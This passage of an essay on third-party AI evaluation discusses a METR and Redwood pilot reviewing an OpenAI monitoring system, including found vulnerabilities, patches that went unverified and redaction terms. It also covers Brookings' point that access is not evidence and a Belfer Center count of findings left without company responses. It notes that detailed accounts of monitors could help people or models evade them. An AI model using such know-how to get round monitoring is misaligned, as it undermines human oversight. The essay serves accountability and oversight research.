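A broad summary gives readers little to test for consistency and nothing to recompute or re-score. Outsiders cannot repeat the review without similar access. Even with access, they would see a different system, because the evaluators assessed the version that existed on or before 21 July and OpenAI was expanding it during the exercise. A reader can only trust METR and Redwood, whose terms kept them from saying whether the summary left out anything important.

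A year earlier, METR was able to answer that question about its evaluation of GPT-5. In reply to a reader, METR's Lucas Sato said the redactions covered details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some context about an interim report. He added that none of this had affected the conclusions. Readers had to take his word for that, but they knew roughly what was missing. Readers of the 2026 summary cannot tell whether OpenAI left the text alone or removed an important paragraph. Apollo Research has since secured better terms for its own work at OpenAI, including the right to explain how redactions limit its conclusions.

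The summary's claims also differ in how far they were independently checked. Two outside researchers examined the system and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them that it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so the only evidence for them comes from OpenAI. The evaluators deserve credit for disclosing this, because a reader could easily have assumed that they had tested the patches.

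These terms have a reasonable defence. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the evaluators said they had not intended the pilot to provide full public transparency. A detailed account of a monitoring system could also help people or models evade it. Giving OpenAI 61 pages and the public a summary made sense if the aim was to help the company find and fix faults. The arrangement is much less suitable for convincing outsiders that the system works, and METR and Redwood themselves expect greater transparency in future evaluations.

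Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a summary. If a regulator or government institute then stated that the summary fairly reflected the 61-page report, readers would have a second opinion without any sensitive details becoming public.

### From access to evidence, and from findings to action

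The title of a September 2026 article from the think tank Brookings, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, draws a distinction that applies to all such arrangements. The article is about how to make the results useful now that leading companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations.

A result is evidence for a claim only if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. Suppose two evaluators each spend four months inside a company with the same access, and both report no concerns. One searched a random sample of logs with a method that had caught most of the misbehaviour planted in a trial. The other read the documents that staff recommended. Only the first would probably have noticed a problem. Readers can't tell the two apart if the reports describe the evaluators' badges, laptops and office space but not how they searched.

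Evaluators still need deep access to do a good search. Charnock and colleagues observe that limited access, information and time can all make an evaluation less rigorous. But a report should treat access as a condition for the work, and then explain which records the evaluators examined and how they chose them.

Even a well-supported finding may not lead to any change. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examines how companies and governments responded to 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models, of which the researchers classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

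Of these 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86 per cent), the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. They found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 (about 19 per cent), but only one case involved binding action.

The 86 per cent of findings counted as having no response includes any that companies fixed quietly. A measure counted as a response only if it was specific, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and the company publicly linked it to the finding. If companies had quietly fixed half of these 154 findings, the share left without a fix would be 43 per cent. Nobody outside the companies knows the true figure, so readers usually cannot check whether a published problem still exists.

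The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. Under such a procedure, the evaluators in the METR and Redwood pilot would return to test OpenAI's patches and be allowed to publish whether the patches worked.
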